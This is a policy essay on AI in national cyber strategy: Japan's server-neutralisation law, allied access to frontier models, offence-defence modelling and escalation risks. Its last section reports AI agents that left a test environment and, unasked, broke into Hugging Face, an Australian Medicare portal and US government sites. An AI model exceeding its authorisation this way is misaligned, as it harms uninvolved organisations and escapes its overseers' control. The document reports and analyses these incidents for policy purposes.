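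The institute's work informed the NCSC's advice and gave ministers evidence to cite when they urged companies to prepare for attacks. AISI and the NCSC are also working out how the state should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office thinks such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Narayan wants the institute to help shape technical standards there.

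A test of whether a model can take over a company's network would also interest people who plan attacks. No public document shows whether the National Cyber Force receives AISI's unpublished results. AISI is a civilian body, whereas the NSA director, who plays a leading role in assessing models for the US government, also commands cyber forces.

The institute can advise ministers only on models it has seen. Most of its early access depends on voluntary agreements with American companies, and the White House interrupted that access in September 2026.

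### Japan's power to disable servers

Japan's parliament passed two laws on "active cyber defence" on 16 May 2025. According to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), the first requires infrastructure companies to report serious incidents, lets the government analyse communications data and creates an independent oversight commission. The second amends the laws on the police and the Self-Defence Forces, Japan's military, to let them enter and neutralise servers used in attacks.

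The powers take effect in stages. The commission began work on 1 April 2026, and the duty to report and the power to neutralise servers took effect on 1 October. The monitoring powers must take effect by 23 November 2027. Until they do, the police may disable hostile servers but will have to find them mainly through companies' reports and tips from allies.

#### What the state may monitor

Japan's government may obtain communications data through agreements with companies and, in some cases, without their consent, according to the outline of the bills in the Cabinet Secretariat's *重要電子計算機に対する不正な行為による被害の防止に関する法律案*. Software then automatically selects "mechanical" information, such as commands sent between machines. The Express Tribune's *Japan passes 'Active cyber defense' taking effect from 2027* reports that purely domestic communications and message content, including the text of emails,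 are off limits.

#### From a suspicious command to a disabled server

In *Japan Shifts to Proactive Cyberdefense* (Taira and Takenaka, 2026), Masaaki Taira, the minister responsible when the laws passed, gave the example of a power company that finds suspicious machine data on an important server. Officials compare the data with traces of known hacking groups, including traces from partner countries, and conclude that somebody has tampered with the system. The police or the Self-Defence Forces then enter the attacker's server, wherever in the world it is, and change its settings or delete its software so that it can no longer be used for attacks.

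Several bodies are involved before that last step. The Cabinet Secretariat coordinates the response. If the attack is part of a repeated campaign that affects national security, Japan's National Security Council considers a policy for dealing with it, under its December 2025 guideline, *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針*. If the server is abroad, officials must also consult one another before acting. The commission, headed by a former chief of the Sapporo High Court, gives final permission, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*.

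In Japan, the police act in most cases. The Self-Defence Forces step in when an attacker is especially well organised, hides in systems for long periods or uses unknown flaws, according to the Ministry of Defense's *なぜ、自衛隊がアクセス・無害化措置を行うの？* (2025).

An independent body that must approve individual operations is a stronger public check than anything in the American process, where the public documents describe approval only within the executive branch. But another of the ministry's explainers, *アクセス・無害化措置で自衛隊はなにをするの？* (2025), says the commission reviews operations beforehand "in principle". That wording leaves room for exceptions, and officials would want to use one in cases such as a fast attack by AI agents.

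The Japanese government treats neutralisation, such as deleting software on someone else's server, as police work. But the deletion is meant to disrupt, and the country hosting the server may see it as an attack. Yamaguchi (2025), in *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*, a paper from the defence ministry's research institute, accepts that some states could regard neutralisation as a violation of their sovereignty, but argues that international law may still excuse it as a response to a serious attack. He recommends testing each measure beforehand to keep its effects within the intended limits. This advice would also suit operations run by AI agents, though an agent that improvises is harder to test in advance.

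#### Where AI comes in

The public outline of the monitoring power calls for "automatic" selection of data, which either a simple list of rules or a language model could do. The opening of the December 2025 guideline describes neutralisation as the work of police officers and members of the Self-Defence Forces. It is unclear whether an officer could give an AI agent a goal and let it carry out the steps.

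Official texts about AI deal mainly with defence. On 18 May 2026, several Japanese departments, including the police agency and the defence ministry, responded to the AI model Claude Mythos Preview by sending infrastructure operators the notice *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026). They warned that attackers would misuse such models and called for "active" use of them in defence, including to find and fix flaws.

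Japan's government also put together a package of measures called Project YATA-Shield. The summary in *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, includes an item on using high-performance AI to strengthen Japan's "cyber response capability". The same phrase is in the short title of the 2025 law, so the item could refer to neutralising servers. But it appears in a list about finding and fixing flaws, along with warnings to software makers, so a defensive meaning is more likely.

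It is too early to judge the law's results. The government had held the power to neutralise servers for five weeks when it announced an emergency cybersecurity package in November. By then, intruders had broken into the systems of dozens of companies and government agencies, according to SecurityWeek's *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026).

### Who got the American models

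A government can use its access to a model to test the model, as AISI does, or to search its own systems for flaws. Searching for flaws does more to protect hospitals and banks directly, but neither use gives the government control over the model's next version.

#### Japan

Japan obtained Mythos Preview through its finance ministry's contacts with Washington. At a ministerial meeting in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised access in about two weeks. In the third week, the minister for Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026) announced that the government and some financial institutions were joining Project Glasswing. According to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*, Anthropic was then extending the programme to about 150 more companies in 15 countries, which first had to meet its security requirements.

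About ten days after the Japanese announcement, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide because of the American export controls. Taira compared this with a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. He said that countries that import oil could use their reserves for a few months, but access to an AI model "stops immediately".

His party would rather develop specialised systems, including military and intelligence software "as close to sovereign AI as possible", than build a wholly Japanese rival to the largest American models, because he sees almost no chance of winning that competition. Japan would continue to use American products in joint operations. This is a ruling party's proposal, not government doctrine. It would give Japan more control over its own military data, but Japan would probably still depend on foreign models to find flaws in widely used software.

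#### The European Union and Germany

European institutions waited longer for Mythos. In May the European Commission said it had tried for weeks to obtain the model, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Germany's federal cyber security agency, the BSI, had opened talks with Anthropic and learned something about how the model worked, but could not test it. BSI head Claudia Plattner told Politico that the availability of such tools had consequences for national and European sovereignty, The Decoder reported.

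The Commission kept pressing Anthropic and meanwhile turned to OpenAI, its main competitor. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the discussions for OpenAI, wrote to offer access to the company's cyber model and began contacting member states, according to the privacy association IAPP. The offer made Europe less dependent on one company but no less dependent on the United States.

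At the end of May, Anthropic agreed to admit ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, to Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU body with access to the Mythos model. The export controls followed, and on 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and promised to intensify its talks with the company, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

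#### Britain

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting Britain's AISI test it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them.

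A senior US official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, so any delay leaves them behind in the search for flaws. Early access would also be useful to American agencies that look for flaws to exploit, though the official gave only the defensive reason.

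De Zoete played down the loss. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and he argued that the models it did test represented "industry-wide capability jumps". That argument would fail if the one model that Britain could not test were much better at hacking than the others.

British ministers responded by lobbying. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would again receive the most powerful models before release. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits his efforts, citing The Telegraph. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he answered that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The October budget was partly a response to the same problem, since a minister defended it by saying Britain could not rely entirely on overseas technology. But an AI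 package of a little over £600 million is small beside what American developers spend, so Britain will probably depend on their goodwill, and Washington's, for years.

### The positions compared

The American row is for comparison. "Not published" means that no public rule or statement appears to exist, though the government may still have a policy.

| | Stated offensive use of AI | Human approval | Policy on disclosing flaws | Access to American frontier models |
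|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Developing targets, planning and analysis before attacks | Officers promise a human in the loop; rule for cyber agents not published | Published 2017 | Voluntary early access for the government |
| Britain | Not published | Warrants and authorisations for operations; rule for AI agents not published | Published 2018 | Early testing by AISI; interrupted in September 2026, restored in October |
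| Japan | Law allows neutralising servers; role of AI unclear | Independent commission, in principle beforehand | Unclear | Mythos Preview for the government and some banks from June 2026 |
| EU institutions | None; member states run their own operations | Not applicable | Member states decide what their agencies keep | Mythos promised to ENISA but not delivered by 1 July 2026; OpenAI offered its cyber model |

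## Does AI favour attackers or defenders, and what should doctrine do about it?

How much a government should spend on AI for attack and for defence depends partly on which side the technology helps more. Researchers use the term "offence–defence balance" for the relative ease of attack and defence. The balance can differ between kinds of attack, and it can change as both sides spend more.

### Two searches for the same ten flaws

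Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, built a simple model of that change. A program contains N hidden flaws. An attacker finds A of them and the defenders find D, each searching at random. The defenders fix whatever they find, so a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defenders have missed it. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker can expect to hold this many useful flaws:

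E = A × (N − D) / N

If a program has ten flaws and each side finds two at random, the defenders have missed eight. Each of the attacker's finds therefore has an 80 percent chance of being useful, and E, the expected number of useful finds, is 1.6. If better tools let each side find five, E rises to 2.5. It falls back to 1.6 at eight each and to zero at ten. Extra effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because two small random searches mostly find different flaws, but it later helps the defenders, because few flaws are left that they haven't found.

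Not every contest works this way. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that adding missiles on both sides would keep favouring the attacker, because some interceptors always miss and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them.

The model also assumes that each fix protects everyone at once. The last column of this table drops that assumption.

| Flaws each side finds | Useful to the attacker if all users install the fixes | Useful against a typical user if half install them |
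|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

If only half of users install the fixes, the attacker keeps gaining as effort increases. When both sides put in equal effort, the advantage starts to shift to the defender only if more than half of users install them. A government that pays for AI to find flaws but not for repairs could therefore keep helping attackers more than defenders.

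*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that the result matters only if organisations invest in defence, since any attacker who makes some effort will beat a defender who makes none. Many small utilities and clinics are closer to making no effort than Microsoft is.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also tested what happens if both sides tend to find the same flaws. Defenders do better, because the attacker knows of fewer flaws that they don't. This could happen if both sides use similar AI tools, and the rediscovery that makes an agency's secret stockpile less useful would then benefit everyone else. The two researchers considered the short-run effect of automated bug-finding ambiguous, but expected it to favour defence decisively in the long run if defenders could find the large majority of flaws in their software, and find them faster than programmers introduce new ones.

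### The case that attackers gain

The pessimistic argument has four premises. An attacker needs only one way in, while defenders have to close all of them. Repair takes longer than attack. Some old equipment never gets repaired. And capable models soon reach people who want to misuse them. If all four hold, AI that speeds up both sides equally leaves more systems exposed.

Security teams have traditionally dealt with the first premise by adding layers, so that an intruder who gets past one barrier meets another. If each of four independent layers stops nine attempts in ten, only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. But an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 10 percent chance of getting through, and one who makes 10,000 has about a 63 percent chance. After Anthropic reported the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Andrew Lohn warned in CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at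 the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) that layered defence could break down against attackers who adapt and work at scale. An attacker's chances are lower against defenders who notice the first hundred failures and respond, but many organisations don't do this.

Cheap attempts also make more targets worth attacking. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents don't need to be expert hackers, because an attacker can afford to fail repeatedly if each failure costs little. Attackers could then turn to the many niche or custom systems that used to be too much trouble. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, an attacker breaks even when a success is worth a hundred times the cost of an attempt.

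The premise about slow repair has the most support from modelling. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models each flaw as a race in weekly rounds. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find it, then write, test and release a patch, which users take about nine more weeks to install. Each step's weekly chance of success depends on the AI model in use. The average times below follow from the chances the paper assigns to two of Anthropic's models.

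| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender releases a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both have Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

When both sides get the better model, both speed up, but the attacker's lead grows from about one week to three. Across five generations of models, attacks in the simulation became more frequent while the defender's overall losses barely changed.

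An older study, CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, found something similar. In its model, if software could write exploits and patches instantly, 30 percent more systems would be exposed after a hundred days than without such technology, because people would still be slow to install the patches. Both results depend heavily on the models' assumptions, but they have the same cause, which is that AI shortens the attack more than it shortens the last stage of repair.

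Defenders of critical infrastructure face the longest delays. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on these systems, describes defenders who must wait for institutional approval and human validation while attackers automate more of their work. It also notes that attacking an industrial plant still requires knowledge of its protocols, safety limits and physical process. A model that is good at breaking into office networks may lack that knowledge, which is a reason not to overstate the danger to old equipment.

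People have also limited the speed of state operations. In a report for the Washington security think tank CNAS (2025), Caleb Withers credits AI with helping defenders so far by letting them scale up their responses to new threats. He thinks more autonomous models could reverse this. Military planners now have to prepare and synchronise cyber operations well in advance, and he expects sufficiently capable AI to remove that constraint. His prediction concerns future systems and predates Mythos Preview, so later tests are more relevant to it than the report's own evidence.

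### How soon capable models spread

A developer can cut off a hacker who uses its closed model, but not one who has downloaded an open-weight model. Defenders therefore have some time to prepare between the release of the best closed models and that of comparable open-weight ones.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put that delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The British institute gave two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, and also ran them on its simulated company network, "The Last Ones". It then compared their release dates with those of the earlier closed models that had the most similar results.

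On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than a model released seven months before it. That older model was not the best of its time, so DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the network was longer than the headline range.

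The delay does not reliably predict when an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its comparison covered progress only up to February 2026 and could not show whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI also has only a few simulated networks for testing, and when a model stalls on one, it may be unclear whether it lacks hacking skill or the ability to plan a long task. The open models may be somewhat better than their results, because AISI did not tune them for the tests.

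Test results for a newer model were slightly reassuring for defenders. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found its capabilities significantly below those of the most recent frontier models. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was better than GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits or attacks.

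Price may matter as much as the delay. A full-length run on AISI's network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who succeeds once in a hundred runs would break even if a success were worth $8,500, $4,600 or $119 respectively. The cheapest model was also the weakest, so it would probably need more runs, but an attacker could afford many more failed runs with it.

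### The case that defenders gain

Defenders have advantages that the pessimistic argument leaves out. A software maker has the source code, while attackers often have only the finished product. It can search that code for flaws and fix them before release, so customers never have to patch them. If AI developers cooperate, it can also get the best model before attackers do.

Landolt and colleagues found that having the model first makes a large difference. In the last row of their race between patch and exploit, the defender releases a patch about a week and a half before the attacker has an exploit. Only about a sixth of users would have installed the patch by the time the exploit is ready, so early access reduces attacks without ending them. In the simulation, the best policy for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was to give defenders about 168 days of exclusive access.

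Policy should not rest on that number alone. Language models playing security experts estimated the chances of success, and the researchers chose the cost of delay from a range in which the length of the wait was a real choice. The preference for some early access is more robust because it held in 80 to 95 percent of the simulations that varied the estimates. The 168 days also fall within AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag. Exclusive access beyond that point would protect little if an open model had already caught up.

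*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), an economist's working paper on Project Glasswing, provides evidence from real software. It compares 13 large American firms that received Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. The Chinese firms had weaker models, such as GLM-5.2, which scored 21.4 on an exploit-writing test, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview. The study covers October 2025 to September 2026 and measures how the difference between the two groups changed after the American firms gained access.

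The firms with Mythos more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms. The average firm with Mythos went from publishing about 4 flaws a month found by its own staff to publishing 32. Mosk found no sign that makers took longer to fix flaws reported by outside researchers. Those researchers kept looking for flaws, but those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' products reported 57 percent fewer there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. Part of that decline may have started before the launch.

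The share of the Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share fell because the firms disclosed more flaws. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 flaws before the launch and 14 of 2,500 after it, the share drops from 1.4 percent to about 0.6 percent. The study is therefore good evidence that publishing many more flaws did not give attackers more to use, which many people had feared. It does not yet show that customers suffered fewer break-ins.

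Two other limits of the study matter for doctrine. Mosk could observe when makers released fixes but not when users installed them. Anthropic also said its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while the study implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. Makers may be promptly repairing the flaws they disclose while a much larger number wait to be fixed.

AI can also defend a network during an attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added AI defenders to simulated networks of the kind that AISI runs without them. On a network of six machines with no defender, an AI attacker captured all six hidden "flags" in under half an hour. With a single defending agent on one workstation, the attacker still captured four, because it got in through another workstation that was undefended. On a larger network, agents protecting every machine cut the attacker's total from 20 of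 30 flags to none.

They did it by blocking traffic so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. A hospital could not do that for long, because its doctors need the servers. A small model that can run on an organisation's own computers did this work as well as a frontier model, and often faster, so countries without reliable access to American models could still automate this part of their defence.

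### Why there is no single balance

The two cases partly concern different systems. The optimistic argument suits a browser that updates itself every few days, while the pessimistic one suits a factory controller that must stay on. Lohn (2025), in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected existing arguments for each side and asked how different levels of AI progress would strengthen or weaken them. The longer study, CSET's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, covers nine arguments for attackers, nine for defenders and 48 about the character of cyber conflict. It lists 44 expected effects and concludes that no single answer fits them all.

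The balance also changes with time. Suppose programmers add 100 new flaws a month to a group of products, and defenders find and fix 5 percent of the hidden ones each month. The number of hidden flaws settles at 2,000, where monthly fixes equal new flaws. If AI raises the share fixed each month to 20 percent, the number falls towards 500 over the following year. This transition is dangerous because attackers have an unusual number of patches to learn from. Afterwards the products are safer, though never free of flaws. If AI-written code also doubles the number of new flaws, the total settles at 1,000 instead of 500.

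Defenders therefore keep a lasting advantage only if they keep up with attackers indefinitely. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers who multiply around each flaw until someone patches it. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both the rate of discovery and the effective rate of patching. Finding flaws quickly therefore doesn't make up for patching them slowly, or the reverse.

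The value of having better models may also be temporary. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that a leader has little advantage left once a field approaches its performance ceiling. If models eventually find nearly every flaw, early access to a slightly better model will not help much, and the outcome will depend on how quickly people repair and replace their systems. No one knows how close models are to that ceiling in hacking.

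### Disrupting the attackers

Supporters of persistent engagement, including the leaders of US Cyber Command and members of Congress such as Don Bacon, see the attackers' advantages as a reason to go on the offensive. They argue that if defenders cannot fix everything, the military should interfere with the attackers, and that it needs better AI than the attackers have to do so. Trump's March strategy also promises to wear down adversaries' capabilities.

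Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula shows why disrupting attackers is tempting. If there are ten flaws and each side finds five, the attacker has, on average, 2.5 flaws that the defenders missed. Operations that halve the attacker's effort cut that to 1.25. Defenders would have to find 50% more flaws to achieve the same result by searching. But a repaired flaw stays repaired, while an attacker with a downloaded model can start again on other servers, so disruption has to continue for as long as its benefits are needed.

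It would count heavily against the doctrine if attackers returned to their old pace within days of an operation, or if years of more operations brought no fall in intrusions. Cyber Command publishes the number of its missions but does not appear to publish how long its targets stay disrupted, so outsiders cannot test the doctrine's claim. The best defence of the doctrine is that even a short interruption is valuable during a transition if companies use it to install patches. Operators also bring back samples of attackers' tools that help defenders. These benefits are a better argument for operations timed to support patching than for constant activity everywhere.

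*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that defenders need offensive agents to match the scale of automated attacks. This argument gives the doctrine less support than the title suggests. A government could accept all of it without sending an agent into a foreign network, because organisations can use such agents to attack their own systems and fix the flaws they find.

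### Defence first, with early access

Landolt and colleagues recommend that developers give new models to defenders before anyone else. Anthropic did so with Project Glasswing, and Britain has paid for AI to search and repair its own systems. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) does not predict a winner, but argues for developing technology and policy that push the balance towards defence, whichever side has the advantage now. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* also identifies several ways defenders can improve their odds.

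A government with a defensive doctrine still has to divide its money between finding flaws before attackers do and repairing systems faster after a break-in. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares the two. If both sides search at the same speed, the attacker finds the flaw first half the time. Doubling the defenders' search speed lowers that to a third of the time, which prevents a third of the expected damage. Doubling the speed of repair prevents half, because each successful attack lasts half as long. This comparison ignores what each improvement costs, and some stolen secrets do their harm in the first hour, before repair can help. Even so, it is a reason to be wary of spending most of the budget on finding bugs.

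The doctrine would be at risk of failing if the number of exploited flaws rose at the companies with early access, if their undisclosed flaws kept accumulating, or if open-weight models caught up faster than users could patch. Critics object that early access protects the customers of a few chosen firms. Mosk concludes that the restricted release created an asymmetry between companies in different countries. Britain's and Europe's difficulties in getting Mythos models show that this asymmetry can disadvantage allies.

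Supporters of early access can reply that patches reach more users than the models do. A clinic in Kenya that runs Windows benefits from Microsoft's access if it installs the updates, and the outside researchers in Mosk's data applied their skills to products that the chosen firms did not make. This argument fails for equipment that gets no updates. A government would have to pay to replace or isolate that equipment, and neither requires a frontier model.

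### Restraint in building attack agents

The argument for restraint starts from the fact that the same tools can serve both attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI developed for defence may speed up offence, and says that how best to steer the balance is an open question. It does not call for a ban on attack tools. American policy has come closest to restraint in the Biden-era conditions on self-spreading attack software, since withdrawn, and in Brigadier General Novotny's promise to keep a human in the loop.

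AISI's figures are the main evidence against restraint. If anyone can download a model only months behind the best closed ones, a state that declines to build attack agents barely delays its rivals and may learn less about the attacks it will face. If tests showed that open models could already do most of what a specialised government agent does, refusing to build such an agent would protect hardly anyone.

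But besides a model, an operational weapon may contain secret exploits, knowledge of particular targets and software for spreading without help. Thieves who stole such a package, as the Shadow Brokers stole the NSA's tools, would skip the months of delay that defenders rely on. So the case for restraint is much stronger for agents that spread by themselves through foreign networks than for agents that attack a closed test range. A government could build test-range agents to find its own weaknesses and still refuse to field self-spreading ones, though its attacks would be somewhat slower.

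## Could AI-run operations escalate, and what rules between states limit them?

An AI agent that enters the wrong foreign network may start a dispute that its government never intended. Strategists use the term escalation for a dispute in which each side responds more severely than the other, up to armed force. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents entered systems without being told to, including one belonging to the Australian government. Agents can therefore stray, but it is much less certain that this would lead to a conflict.

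### How a spying mission could become a crisis

Suppose Country A's intelligence service sends an AI agent to copy trade papers from Country B's economics ministry. The agent finds a password that also opens a water company's network, and uses it because the company's files mention the ministry. Nobody approved that target, so the agent has exceeded its authority.

Country B's engineers then find a foreign intruder close to the controls of their pumping stations. At this stage espionage and preparation for sabotage look the same, so the engineers consider whether a water company has anything worth spying on. American agencies reasoned this way in February 2024, when they concluded that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had entered power, water and transport networks to disrupt them in a future crisis. They based this partly on the targets' low intelligence value. China denied the accusation.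 The reasoning is sound if people chose the targets, but a target that an AI agent picked along the way is much weaker evidence of what its government wants.

Now suppose that both countries have automated defences that disable any foreign server they consider hostile. Country B's system disables a server that the agent was using, Country A's system treats this as an attack and disables two of Country B's, and so on. If each action provokes k actions from the other side on average, the number of actions after n exchanges is:

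A(n) = kⁿ

If k is 0.5, the exchange soon dies out. If k is 1.5, one action grows to about 130 after twelve exchanges. At five minutes per exchange, this takes an hour, which may be too short for ministers to find out what is happening. If officials on both sides need four hours to approve each response, the same growth takes two days. Human approval doesn't lower k by itself, but it gives somebody time to telephone the other government.

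The evidence for these dangers is uneven. AI agents have strayed, and governments have long had trouble distinguishing espionage from preparation for attack, but no two states' automated systems are known to have attacked each other in this way. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who worries about military AI, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war are still lacking.

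### Why cyber incidents have seldom led to force

Research on older cyber operations is fairly reassuring. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness catalogued cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found that most rivals had not launched cyber attacks on each other, and those that had were restrained. In survey experiments by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage.

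Individual cases also suggest that states rarely answer cyberattacks with military force. In 2017 NotPetya, malware that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine around the world and cost companies billions of dollars. Western governments responded with public blame, sanctions and criminal charges. Cyber operations can also replace force. In June 2019 President Trump called off air strikes on Iran, and the United States reportedly carried out a cyber operation instead. The best-known exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes.

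Whether the finding applies to AI agents depends on what caused the restraint. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, who study cyber strategy, argued in 2019 that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation. Gaining access to a target takes a long time, so a state often can't retaliate quickly in kind. The effects are usually limited and hard to predict. An attack also tends to reveal the access it used, which intelligence agencies would rather keep.

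AI weakens the first of these reasons if it shortens preparation, and the third if it lets agencies easily replace the access they lose. The second looks more durable, because wiping a server still does less harm than a missile strike. Leaders also still have political reasons for restraint, since they can ignore or deny a hack more easily than an air strike. But these reasons limit escalation only if leaders get to decide. The record of restraint comes from operations that people planned and responded to, so it is weak evidence about how two automated systems would respond to each other.

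It applies better to AI-run espionage. Trump hardly objected when officials suspected China-linked hackers of using ARTEX against American agencies. But he was trying to improve relations with Beijing and had good reason to play down the breaches. His mild response doesn't show what another leader would do, or how anyone would react to an intrusion in a power grid.

### The intrusions by OpenAI's agents

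#### Hugging Face

On 16 July, the American company Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into its infrastructure, according to Hendrix (2026) in *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI*. Hugging Face had told the FBI about the break-in without knowing who or what was responsible, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that, five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said two of its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills, and they had left the test environment.

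The intruders read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test they were taking. Although their goal was narrow, they attacked a company that had no part in the test. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that they found and used numerous zero-days.

The incident stayed within the United States, and Hugging Face's chief executive decided not to take legal action, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* In the same article, law professor Gabriel Weil said that OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had broken in, but that American law for now treats AI agents very differently.

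#### The Medicare portal

On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent hacked a foreign government's system while researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* called this the first known case of AI hacking a government network. People had already used AI agents to attack governments, but nobody seems to have asked this agent to break in.

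Documents that the government gave to parliament, summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show long delays in reporting the incident. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, almost two months after it happened. On 10 September the company emailed a public address for security tips, and staff there noticed the message about 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

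Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). His government set up a task force, ordered a rapid review and considered whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that the company had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents and confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five Australian government websites.

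In November the government accepted all the review's recommendations. AI companies would have to report such incidents immediately, and a new regulator would assess models and could impose penalties, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Ministers plan to introduce these rules in parliament in 2027. Canberra treated the intrusion as a company's failure and does not appear to have accused Washington of anything.

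#### American government websites

The activity on US government sites was milder. One agent tried and failed to hack the Education Department's website, according to the research lab Transluce. Another used login details it found online to get public Census Bureau data, and others reposted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. OpenAI said none of this amounted to a breach.

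The agencies largely agreed. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, the SEC said it knew of no unauthorised access to non-public information, the Commerce Department said the census data was public, and the Education Department had found no effect on its systems. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who co-chairs the AI caucus in Congress, was more worried, telling CNN the incident was "another example of a loss of human control". *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials had warned in August that government systems could face unintended intrusions by agents.

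### Why an accident can look like a state operation

None of these cases led to a diplomatic crisis, but the circumstances were favourable. The United States and Australia are close allies, the agents did little damage, and OpenAI eventually came forward. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) predicts that there would have been "an international crisis" if a Chinese company's model had attacked Hugging Face. That is a guess, and Trump's later reaction to ARTEX is some evidence against it. But American officials would surely have asked whether Beijing was behind the attack, and they would have had trouble finding out.

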